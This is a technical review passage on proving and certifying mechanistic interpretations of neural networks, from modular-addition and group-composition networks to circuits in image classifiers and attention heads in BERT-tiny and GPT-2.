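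The pizza formula for the logits omits some parts of the network's computation that matter. The formula is |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies k. It accounts for 86% of the variation in the network's logits, while the same formula without the first factor accounts for 98%. When that factor is near zero, the pizza formula hardly separates the correct answer from the others. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and that this response favours the correct answer in exactly those cases.

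### Composing rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group operation. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each has an inverse. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, worked mainly with S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Their networks receive two rearrangements, x and y, and must name the rearrangement x⋆y that results from combining them. With one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, a network gives each candidate z the logit

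f(z | x, y) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)].

Two research groups had already explained such networks in different ways. Chughtai and colleagues used *representations*, which assign a matrix ρ(x) to each rearrangement x so that combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. They found that each neuron's weights come from a single *irreducible* representation, one that does not split into smaller ones. Stander and colleagues used *cosets*, which in S₅ include sets like "all rearrangements that send object 1 to position 3". They observed that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant on cosets and that the neuron is inactive when the correct answer lies in a particular set. When the neuron is active, it is therefore evidence against every answer in that set.

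Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both observations. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced points b₁, …, b₅ in four-dimensional space, and the matrix of any rearrangement just moves these points among themselves. There is a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points (b, b′), and all of them share a direction a. Up to scaling, the weights are

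l(x) = b·ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′, u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′.

Since x and y only permute the points, and the sum runs over all pairs, we can relabel the points without changing the total. After relabelling, the logit of z depends only on t = x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, which leaves everything in place exactly when z is the correct answer. Writing αⱼ for a·bⱼ, and t(j) for the index of the point to which t sends bⱼ, the logit is, up to scaling,

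constant − Σⱼ ReLU(α_t(j) − αⱼ).

For the correct answer, no point moves, so the sum is zero. If the five α values differ, any other answer moves some point to one with a higher α, which lowers that answer's logit. The margin is the smallest gap between two α values and is the same for all 14,400 inputs.

### An idealised model and its margin

The proof turns this explanation into an *idealised model*, a network of the same shape whose weights follow the formulas exactly. The idealised model is the surrogate g. The verifier needs two numbers for each input. M is a lower limit on the margin by which g prefers the correct answer. L is an upper limit on how much of that margin the differences between f and g could remove:

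L ≥ max |f(z) − g(z)| + g(x⋆y) − f(x⋆y),

where the maximum is over the wrong answers z. The real network's margin is then at least M − L, so the network is right whenever M exceeds L. The share of inputs for which this holds is the proved accuracy. This is a slightly sharper version of the rule that a margin above 2δ guarantees the same answer.

Computing M takes a single run of the idealised model, since its margin is the same for every input. To find L, the verifier splits the difference between the networks much as differential verification does, into a term for the change in output weights, a term for the change in activations, and the change in bias. Each of the first two terms is a sum of 128 products, which cannot exceed the product of the lengths of the two vectors involved. This bound lets the verifier avoid computing 120 logits for each of the 14,400 inputs. In theory that makes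 it about 120 times faster than brute force, but it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

An automated search labels each neuron with a representation and a pair of points. One step of the search was fragile, so Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. This selection is valid because wrong labels can only lower the bound. The 0.75 seconds does not include the search time. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and the study does not account for floating-point error.

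The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅. The bounds fell into two clusters, with roughly half the networks near 100% and the rest at 0%. Inspection showed that another 45 networks did not fit the explanation, because the direction *a* varied between neurons in some and some of the 25 pairs were missing in others. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks that did fit and 50.4% for all 100, so those that did not fit added essentially nothing to the overall average. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues suspect that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum the way the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

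The explanation held less often for some other groups. It failed for 48 of 100 networks trained on S₄, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, and for 78 of 100 trained on A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements. An attempt to bound the cross-entropy loss, which also reflects the network's confidence, gave no meaningful bound even for S₅.

### Choosing between explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset explanation, but it could not prove an accuracy above 0% for any of the networks. For one of these networks, the representation-based verifier proved 100% accuracy.

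The coset explanation is true of all the S₅ networks in the study, whose weights are nearly constant on cosets. But many different networks have this property, including some that would perform badly. The explanation does not specify how active a neuron is when it counts against some answers, or how its output weights vary among the other answers, so the verifier has to use averages and worst cases. Its idealised model still had a positive margin, but the upper bound on the model's distance from the real network was far larger than that margin. The explanation also omits the bias, which is large in practice, and training networks without a bias did not help.

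A neuron has the structure that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues describe if and only if its input weights come from a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Their explanation therefore includes the coset observation and also describes how the neurons' weights relate to one another. In this comparison, the bounds measured how complete an explanation was, not whether it was true.

Experiments that intervened on the networks did not reveal this difference. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by changing parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group's only cosets are single elements and the whole group, so the explanation can't apply. All the results would still have seemed to support it. For example, exchanging the weights for the two inputs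 cut accuracy to about 4% (1% in S₅), and replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss in both cases.

A high bound is strong evidence, since the verifier cannot prove 100% unless the weights are close to the idealised model. A bound of 0% is much harder to interpret, since it can result from a wrong explanation, a true but incomplete one, or a loose method. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues admit that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been too strong, and that turning an informal explanation into a bound is an informal step. They also wrote the verifiers for both sides of the comparison, and someone defending the coset explanation might have found a better verifier for it. For the 45 networks that did not fit their own explanation, finding out why the bound had failed required a separate inspection of the weights.

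### Testing equivalence instead of proving it

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out conditions that an explanation should meet but check them on samples. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms, each on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a chosen distribution:

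1. Running the explanation from the start to any step gives the same symbols as translating the network's activations there.
2. Each step of the explanation gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own translated activations.
3. Replacing the first part of the network, up to any step, with the explanation leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

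The other two axioms are still needed alongside the axioms about single steps, because errors can accumulate. If each step in a chain of 100 fails on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could fail on up to 100% of them.

Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs and reporting the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This statistical guarantee takes little computation to obtain, but it is not a proof.

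The main example is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true (a 2-SAT problem). In the proposed explanation, the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test different ways of setting the variables to true or false, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of them is active enough. The first layer's symbols matched on every test input, giving ε = 0.00004. For the 34 neurons, ε was 0.18 with a detailed description of each neuron and 0.31 with a simpler one. The simpler description did better on the final answer, with ε = 0.003 against 0.013, so an explanation can match a network's answers more closely while describing its internal steps less accurately.

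The other example is a network that adds modulo 113, which Nanda and colleagues had explained in terms of trigonometric functions. The explanation matched on every test input, with ε = 0.000335. (There are only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so running all of them would have given an exact count instead of a confidence interval.) The match depends on a generous definition at the middle step, where two states count as equal if they have the same effect on everything downstream. When Palumbo and colleagues instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, ε rose to 1. A numerical bound on the residual, like the one for quadrature, would show how far apart the values are without requiring a choice of what counts as a match.

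### Later work

Several later papers prove that idealised networks of these types work. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs ReLU networks for modular addition from square and cosine waves and proves that their accuracy almost surely becomes perfect as the number of neurons goes to infinity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for neurons with random phases. Random phases turn the rectangle sum into an average over random samples, and the chance of a large error shrinks as the number of neurons grows. These theorems correspond to M in the group study, but they have no counterpart to L, which ties the idealised model to a particular set of trained weights.

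*Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same distinction for groups in general, between the theorem that the representation-based algorithm is correct and the empirical finding that trained networks use it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues came close to proving the empirical finding for the networks with high bounds. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the finding by analysing training, and proves that an idealised form of training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation.

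Other researchers have tried to reconcile the rival accounts of modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) does this with "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that a neuron treats similarly but not identically. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that the first-layer neurons of many architectures fit one simple formula. Its evidence is the quality of the curve fits, which does not bound the worst-case error.

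The direct successor to the two proof studies is *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). It addresses what it calls the key bottleneck, that a person had to write a new proof for every model and task. Its starting point is a *crosscoder*, a trained dictionary that describes a network's activations at many layers as combinations of shared features. Let εₗ be a bound on the distance between the activations at layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

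εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and τₗ bounds the new error that arises in the layer. The same recipe works for any network that has a crosscoder, but the earlier error grows whenever Kₗ exceeds 1. If every Kₗ were 3, ten layers would multiply the first error by about 59,000.

To limit the computation needed for τₗ in an MLP layer, the proof treats each neuron as if its input came only from its strongest feature and counts the other features as error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's input by absolute size. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

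## Circuits in small image classifiers

The proofs for the maximum-finding and group networks each began with a person working out a formula for the network. Hadad and colleagues instead use a circuit cut out of the network as the surrogate, and bound the residual with an ordinary neural network verifier. This makes the procedure automatic, and they ran it on four small image networks. However, it only returns a list of components and doesn't explain what they compute.

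### Two properties of a circuit

An *input-robust* circuit C stays close to the network f when the input changes slightly and the components outside the circuit keep fixed values α:

‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of one of the chosen images.

A *patching-robust* circuit stays close when the omitted components change. The image x is now fixed and α varies:

The output of circuit C on image x stays within δ of the full network's output when the components outside C are fixed at any activations α that the network produces there on some image within ε of x. Formally, ‖f_C(x | C̄ = α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every such α.

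Both definitions allow a norm over all the outputs, but the main experiments compare only the logit of the correct class. Nothing limits the other logits, so a certified circuit could still rank another class first, and the rule that a margin above 2δ guarantees the same answer does not apply.

Hadad and colleagues stack the network and a copy of the circuit so that they can use a standard verifier, α,β-CROWN. They call this a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier checks that their logits for the correct class differ by at most δ. For patching robustness, the circuit receives x and the full network receives a nearby image z. Extra connections copy the omitted components' values from the network into the circuit. A version with three branches checks both properties at once. α,β-CROWN has to split the problem into cases before the parts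 that the two halves share can cancel.

Hadad and colleagues do not mention outward rounding. They describe only one numerical precaution, which is letting the fixed image vary by 0.00001 in the patching test to keep the verifier stable. Their certificates are best read as proofs up to rounding error, like those for the maximum-finding networks. The rounding error is probably tiny compared with tolerances of 0.1 to 5, but this is a guess until someone bounds the error.

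### Removing components one at a time

The search starts from the complete network and considers each component once, from the last layer to the first. It sets the component to zero and runs the verifier on what remains. If the verifier proves that the logit stays within δ over the whole region, the search removes the component permanently; otherwise, it keeps it. The verifier has 45 seconds per query to split cases, and a timeout must count as a failure, so a circuit may keep unnecessary components.

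For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with a much weaker check, which only compares the logits on the chosen images. Each circuit covers a batch of three test images from one class, all correctly classified by the network. They used 100 batches per network, or 129 for traffic signs.

The MNIST network recognises handwritten digits. Its 34 components are the 13 and 11 neurons in its two hidden layers and its 10 outputs. In the other three networks, the components are convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image. The CIFAR-10 network sorts small photographs into ten classes, and the GTSRB network recognises German traffic signs. TaxiNet takes an image of a runway and predicts one number for steering a taxiing aircraft. Its tolerance of 0.92 is about the size of the network's typical error.

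| Network | Components | ε | δ | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Proved circuit: size | Seconds to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

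All the proved circuits held over the region by construction, because the search keeps only circuits that the verifier has passed. The sampled search took less than a second. The proofs took about 18 seconds per component on MNIST and 41 on CIFAR-10.

Requiring a proof added few neurons to the circuits. On MNIST, the proved circuit had on average about four neurons that the sampled one lacked, and the sampled circuit had fewer than one that the proved one lacked. So the sampling search, which needs less compute, found most of the right neurons but removed a few too many.

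The share of sampled circuits that fail depends heavily on the radius of the region used to test them. The search tested them on only three points, while the later test covered the whole region around those points. At a radius of zero, they would all pass. On CIFAR-10, cutting the radius from 0.015 to 0.007 raised the share that held from 46.5% to 73.7%. On TaxiNet, 62.2% held at a radius of 0.001 and 2% at 0.01. A search that also tested adversarial images inside the region would be a stronger baseline, but there is no such comparison.

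The tolerance δ has a less predictable effect, because a looser one makes the final test easier but also lets the search remove more. On MNIST, raising δ from 0.5 to 3 increased the share that held from 15.6% to 34%. On TaxiNet, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 reduced the share from 32.1% to 6.1%.

The choice of output measure matters at least as much. Hadad and colleagues also tested MNIST circuits under a condition closer to what a user would care about: the correct digit had to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Under that condition, 73% of the sampled circuits held, with an average of 5.2 neurons, compared with 12 for the proved circuits. When all ten logits had to stay within 4, only 6% of the sampled circuits held, and the proved circuits kept an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

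The proved circuits explain less as the region grows, because they approach the full network, and a circuit that keeps the whole network explains nothing. At a radius of 0.01, the TaxiNet circuits kept 7.9 of 8 filters. At 0.05, the MNIST circuits kept 28.8 of 34 neurons. Even the 15.8 in the table overstates the reduction, because nine of the 34 neurons are outputs for the wrong digits, which the search can always remove since they can't affect the one logit being compared. CIFAR-10 is the most convincing case, with roughly a quarter of the filters left.

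### Robustness to patching

In the patching experiments, the comparison circuits came from searches that set omitted components to zero or to their average over 100 training images.

| Network | ε | δ | Held, zero patching | Held, mean patching | Proved circuit: size | Seconds to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 |
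| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 |

The percentages leave out batches on which the verifier ran out of time. On CIFAR-10 that was 31% of them.

On MNIST the proved circuits were smaller than the comparison circuits, which had 19 to 20 neurons. This is less surprising given that the patched values come from images close to x, so the omitted components still supply nearly their usual contribution. If the region contained only x, they would supply exactly that contribution, and every circuit would pass, including an empty one. Consistent with this, when the TaxiNet radius fell to 0.005, all the mean-patched circuits passed and the proved circuits shrank to 4.6 filters. In a later experiment that combined both properties, one run returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded.

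Patching robustness over a small region therefore shows that a circuit tolerates slight changes elsewhere in the network, but not that it can perform the task without the rest of the network. Testing that would require a region wide enough to include quite different images, and the proofs get harder as the region grows.

### How small is the circuit?

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be "as small as possible" and illustrate them with a toy network on two bits, x₁ and x₂. It has six components:

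v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂.

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Any bit XORed with itself is 0. The network XORs all six components. Its output is x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. A circuit works if the XOR of its components is also x₂ on every input.

| Kind | Requirement on a working circuit | Example |
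|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅. It describes v₁ as the only essential component, but removing any one of the five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal too. The full network shows the difference, because v₆ can go.)

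Stronger guarantees require more checks. A binary search over an ordered list of components is enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit. It finds a point where removing the first m components is harmless but removing one more is not, which takes about six checks for 34 neurons. The search described above takes 34 checks. Repeating that search until no more components can be removed takes up to 595 checks and guarantees local minimality.

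A locally minimal circuit can still be far larger than necessary. In the toy network, the repeated search removes v₆ and then stops at five components, although v₁ alone would be enough. Cancelling pairs cause this problem, which also occurs in ordinary networks. For example, in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x on [0, 1], removing any one term changes the output, so the search keeps all three, but removing the first two together changes nothing.

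The search avoids this problem if the test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The test on the toy network isn't monotonic, because v₁ works alone but not with v₂. Under a monotonic test, a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. If the search keeps a component because removing it would break the circuit at that stage, removing it from any later circuit would break that one too. Each later circuit is a subset of the earlier one, so if it worked without the component, the earlier circuit would have as well.

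Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic under three conditions. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at once, the patching region must contain the input region, and the network's activations must be "closed under concatenation". The last condition means that if we take some components' values from one image and the rest from another, a single image in the region must produce the same combination.

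This condition is hard for a network with several layers to meet. In the MNIST network, the first hidden layer's values determine the second's, so the first layer's values from one image can occur with the second layer's values from another only if the second layer has the same values on both images. The condition therefore fails unless the second layer is constant over the whole region, and the theorem does not establish minimality for the networks in the experiments. The proved bounds on the residual still hold.

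Interval bounds would make the test monotonic. Suppose the test lets each omitted neuron vary independently over its IBP interval, computed on a region that contains the input region. A neuron added to the circuit then takes a value inside that interval, which the earlier proof already covered. The test would also be harder to pass, because it includes combinations of values that the network never produces, so the circuits might be larger.

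To look for the smallest working circuit, Hadad and colleagues use *blocking sets*, groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If the test is monotonic, the smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest working circuit, and a partial list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on its size. On 50 single MNIST images, they checked the 6,579 groups of up to three neurons. In some runs, the lower limit equalled the size of the circuit that the simple search had found. Because the limit relies on monotonicity, this suggests but does not prove that those circuits were the smallest possible.

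Complexity theory gives general reasons to expect such difficulties. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) formalises many versions of the search for circuits in simple layered networks and proves many of them intractable in the worst case. Some remain intractable even when features of the network or the circuit are restricted, or when an approximate answer is enough. More modest goals can be tractable, such as finding quasi-minimal circuits, which the paper introduces. These results concern only finding circuits, and proving a bound over a continuous region also makes each check an NP-complete verification problem.

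Older work proves similar statements about inputs. A set of pixels is a *sufficient reason* for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees that the prediction stays the same, however the other pixels change within a given region. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023), the source of the TaxiNet network, finds such sets by freeing pixels one at a time and keeping fixed those for which the verifier cannot rule out a change in the prediction. The search has the same form as the one for circuits, but here monotonicity is guaranteed, because fixing more pixels leaves fewer images to check and so can never break a proof. The result identifies which parts of the image were enough for the prediction, but does not describe how the network computed the prediction from them.

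### Would other examples have given another circuit?

A bound on a circuit's residual does not measure how much the circuit depends on the images used to find it. Anani and colleagues address this by rerunning a discovery method on random subsets of its dataset and keeping the components it selects consistently.

Their formula for the number of tolerated edits, r, follows from a short argument. Each run deletes every example with probability p. Changing one example can affect a run only if that example survives deletion, so r changes leave a run untouched with probability at least pʳ. A component's chance of selection can therefore shift by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it stays above one half as long as

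pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

Solving for r gives the formula. The argument establishes only that the majority vote stays the same, while the theorem states that the decision at threshold τ does. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one edit could lower a component's share of the runs from 96% to 56%. The component would keep its majority, but the procedure would abstain on it and leave it out of the circuit. So the guarantee rules out a reversal of the vote, but a rerun could still return a different circuit.

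Those settings are for the image networks, where each class had 50 images and the guarantee covers a single edit. For GPT-2, with 100 prompts per task, it covers 8 to 59 edits. The guarantees for 42 or more edits use p = 0.99, so a run includes one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs include none. A component can then be selected in more than 85% of runs, the lowest threshold used, only if the discovery method also selects it when given no prompts, so these guarantees depend on what the method does without data. The stated 99.9% confidence accounts for sampling error from drawing 1,000 random subsets, not for this dependence.

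The method needs no verifier, so it scales much better than the proofs above. On ResNet-101, an image network with 3,840 candidate channels, an ordinary circuit took 1.0 seconds and a certified one took only 2.4, because the certified method's runs can share most of their computation.

The experiments show how large a certified circuit's residual can be. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues present this as better generalisation, but each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%. The circuits are poor surrogates for the network here, because the gap in accuracy means they disagree with it on at least 87% of the images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the network scores 78%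 and the circuits 95%, they disagree on at least 17%.

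## Attention heads in BERT-tiny and GPT-2

Most explanations of language models are about attention heads, which the image classifiers in the previous section don't have. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that heads in two pretrained models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), keep attending to the same tokens when their input changes slightly.

### Why attention is hard to bound

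An attention head computes its scores, weights and output from three short vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. At position i, with j running over the positions that the head can see, the formulas are

sⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ), output = Σ aⱼvⱼ.

Here d is the length of the query, 64 in GPT-2, and the step from scores to weights is the *softmax*.

When the whole text can vary, both the query and the key can vary, so each score is a sum of 64 products of uncertain numbers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes linear relaxation as first bounding every entry of the queries and keys and then relaxing their products. For example, if x and y both lie in [−1, 1], then (x + 1)(y + 1) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ −x − y − 1. At x = y = 0 this lower bound is −1, although the product is 0. The bounds on all 64 products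 can be loose in this way, and the errors add up even where the true products would cancel.

The softmax looks worse than it is. If each score has a known interval, a weight is smallest when its own score is at the lower end and all the others are at their upper ends:

smallest aⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(highest sₗ − lowest sⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the other positions. The largest weight follows by swapping "highest" and "lowest". Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that if no score interval is wider than Δ, no weight can differ by more than a factor of e^Δ from its value at the midpoints, however long the text is. The softmax does magnify wide score intervals, but the width comes from the products.

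Ataei also proves that the products make the exact problem hard. Finding the head's largest output is NP-hard even with only two tokens, one of which supplies the query, when each token's vector varies in a box. Once the score can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the largest output to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. Both results apply only when the query varies. With a fixed query, computing the exact worst case for a GPT-2 head takes a median of 0.13 seconds.

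Layer normalisation can also make the intervals much wider. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the division produces enormous intervals. In BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues found that plain intervals reached a width of about 10¹⁵ after one layer. This happens partly because each coordinate is bounded separately, as if the full perturbation could apply to all of them at once. Ataei calculates that bounding coordinates this way overestimates the second-order part of the variance in GPT-2 by a factor of 767.

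Zhang and colleagues limit how wide the bounds can get by using an exact property of normalised vectors. Before the learned scale and shift, the n entries of such a vector add up to zero and their squares add up to at most n, so no entry can exceed √(n − 1), or 27.7 in GPT-2. But this limit holds for every possible input, so a bound that relies on it gives little information about a particular region. In a test model with vectors of length 128, the average width of the final bound was 233 or 234 at every radius from 0.01 to 0.10.

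### Weights that add up to one

Suppose a verifier has enclosed three attention weights in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Treated separately, these intervals don't determine which token gets the most attention, since the first two weights could both be 0.5. But attention weights sum to one, and the lower bounds already sum to one, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first token therefore leads by 0.2.

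This example, from Zhang and colleagues, is extreme. The softmax formula above would never produce these intervals, because each weight can reach both ends of the interval the formula gives it. Here the first weight can't reach 0.7, because the other two would then have to share 0.3, and their lower bounds add up to 0.5.

A more realistic case has three tokens, each with exp(sⱼ) between 1 and 2, whose values in some direction are 0, 1 and 4. The softmax formula puts every weight in [0.2, 0.5]. How small can the head's output in that direction be?

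- Treating the weights separately gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.0.
- Requiring them to add up to one gives 1.1, at the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).
- The true minimum is 1.2, at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are impossible because the first is 2.5 times the last, and no exponential can be more than twice another.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) finds the true minimum quickly. It sorts the tokens by value and proves that, in some worst case, every token below a cut-off has its highest score and every token above it has its lowest. With 16 tokens, that leaves 17 cases to check instead of 65,536. It also proves that no method can give a tighter bound using only the score intervals and the values.

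They tested the method on small image classifiers with a single attention layer. One set of models distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and each pixel could change by 3% of its range. With images cut into 16 patches, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new method certified 77.8%. With 49 patches, the figures were 46.5% and 92.5%. The gain was smaller for models that also had an MLP. On Fashion-MNIST clothing photographs, with pixel changes of 2%, the certified share of all images rose from 5.6% to 14.0%.

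On isolated attention blocks, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for CROWN with optimised slopes and several minutes for branch and bound. The certificates concern the predicted class, not an explanation. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi computed them in ordinary floating point. They also describe a version with outward rounding, but used it only to check the softmax step on small problems.

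### Three questions about a head

Zhang and colleagues certify three properties of a head's attention over an input region:

- **Top token:** does the same token always get the largest weight?
- **Attention mass:** do the weights on certain chosen tokens always add up to at least a given threshold?
- **Entropy:** how concentrated is the attention? The entropy, −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ, is 0 if one token gets all the attention and log n if n tokens share it equally.

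The sum constraint can tighten bounds on attention mass. In the example with three weights in [0.2, 0.5], the lower ends alone guarantee only 0.4 for the first two tokens together. But the weights sum to 1 and the third is at most 0.5, so the first two must add up to at least 0.5.

To prove which token gets the most attention, it is better to compare the attention scores directly, without using the weights. A larger score always means a larger weight, so a proof only has to show that one token's score stays above the others. Any two of these scores contain the same query, and a good method should let the shared part cancel.

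*Polynomial zonotopes* make this possible. They describe each quantity with shared error terms, as ordinary zonotopes do, but also allow products and powers of those terms. Suppose that one disturbance α, between −1 and 1, moves the query and two keys:

q = 2 + α, k₁ = 2 + α, k₂ = 1 + α.

The scores, leaving out the division by √d, are qk₁ = 4 + 4α + α² and qk₂ = 2 + 3α + α². Their difference is 2 + α, which lies in [1, 3], so the first token always scores higher. Interval arithmetic can't prove this because its bounds on the scores, [1, 9] and [0, 6], overlap. An ordinary zonotope has to replace each α² with a new error term. If the two scores get different terms, the bound on their difference is [0, 4], which includes a tie at 0.

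In a real head, every entry of every token's vector has its own α, so the difference between two scores is a quadratic polynomial in thousands of variables. Zhang and colleagues bound each of its terms separately, using the fact that α² is never negative. The polynomial is exact in BERT-tiny's first layer. GPT-2 normalises its vectors before they enter the head, so its polynomial needs an extra error term.

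### Two heads that look for repeated names

Wang and colleagues had earlier explained how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They labelled two heads in the first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as *duplicate-token heads*, which attend from a repeated name to its earlier copy. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 such sentences. They certified the top token at the second occurrence of the name, allowing every entry of every token's vector to change by up to a radius ε.

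| Head | Expected attention without perturbation | Certified, ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (duplicate-token) | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 (duplicate-token) | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

The two labelled heads differ sharply. Zhang and colleagues say that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal this difference, which is an overstatement, since head 0.1 already failed on 24 of the 60 unperturbed sentences. The certificates still add information, because head 0.6 behaved as expected on even fewer sentences than head 0.1 but had a much more stable top token. At ε = 0.002, every candidate head that Zhang and colleagues tested for this role failed.

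Zhang and colleagues separately tested all the first-layer heads at ε = 0.001. They certified 70.2% of cases, and their attacks failed to change the top token in 72.7%. Most of the failed certificates in this test were therefore due to real changes in the top token, not loose bounds, and the same is probably true of head 0.1.

Stability also doesn't show that a head does anything useful. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 both kept their top tokens on all 60 sentences at ε = 0.001, but a head that always attended to the first word would pass too. In a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained to find a marked token, it was better to remove the more stable head. Across 20 training runs, keeping the head whose attention responded to the input gave an average accuracy of 84.5% under attack, compared with 78.5% when they chose the head by the size of its gradients.

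### Deeper layers rest on an estimate

To certify a later head, the method must first enclose everything the earlier layers could output. Passing polynomial zonotopes through the model layer by layer fails quickly, and in GPT-2 it certified nothing in the second layer.

Zhang and colleagues instead replace all the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the original input. If F stands for those layers and J is the matrix of their slopes at the original input x₀, then

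F(x₀ + u) = F(x₀) + Ju + remainder.

The remainder depends on how much the slopes change within the region. A proof needs an upper limit on that change, but Zhang and colleagues measure the slopes at 30 sampled points, take the largest change, and enlarge it by a safety factor.

| Model and layer | ε | Top token certified | Top token survived attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
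| GPT-2, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The result for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, covers 384 combinations of head and position from only three texts. Each text took about 2,700 seconds. Doubling the radius to 0.001 cut the certified share to 13.5%. The GPT-2 result for the third layer comes from a single text.

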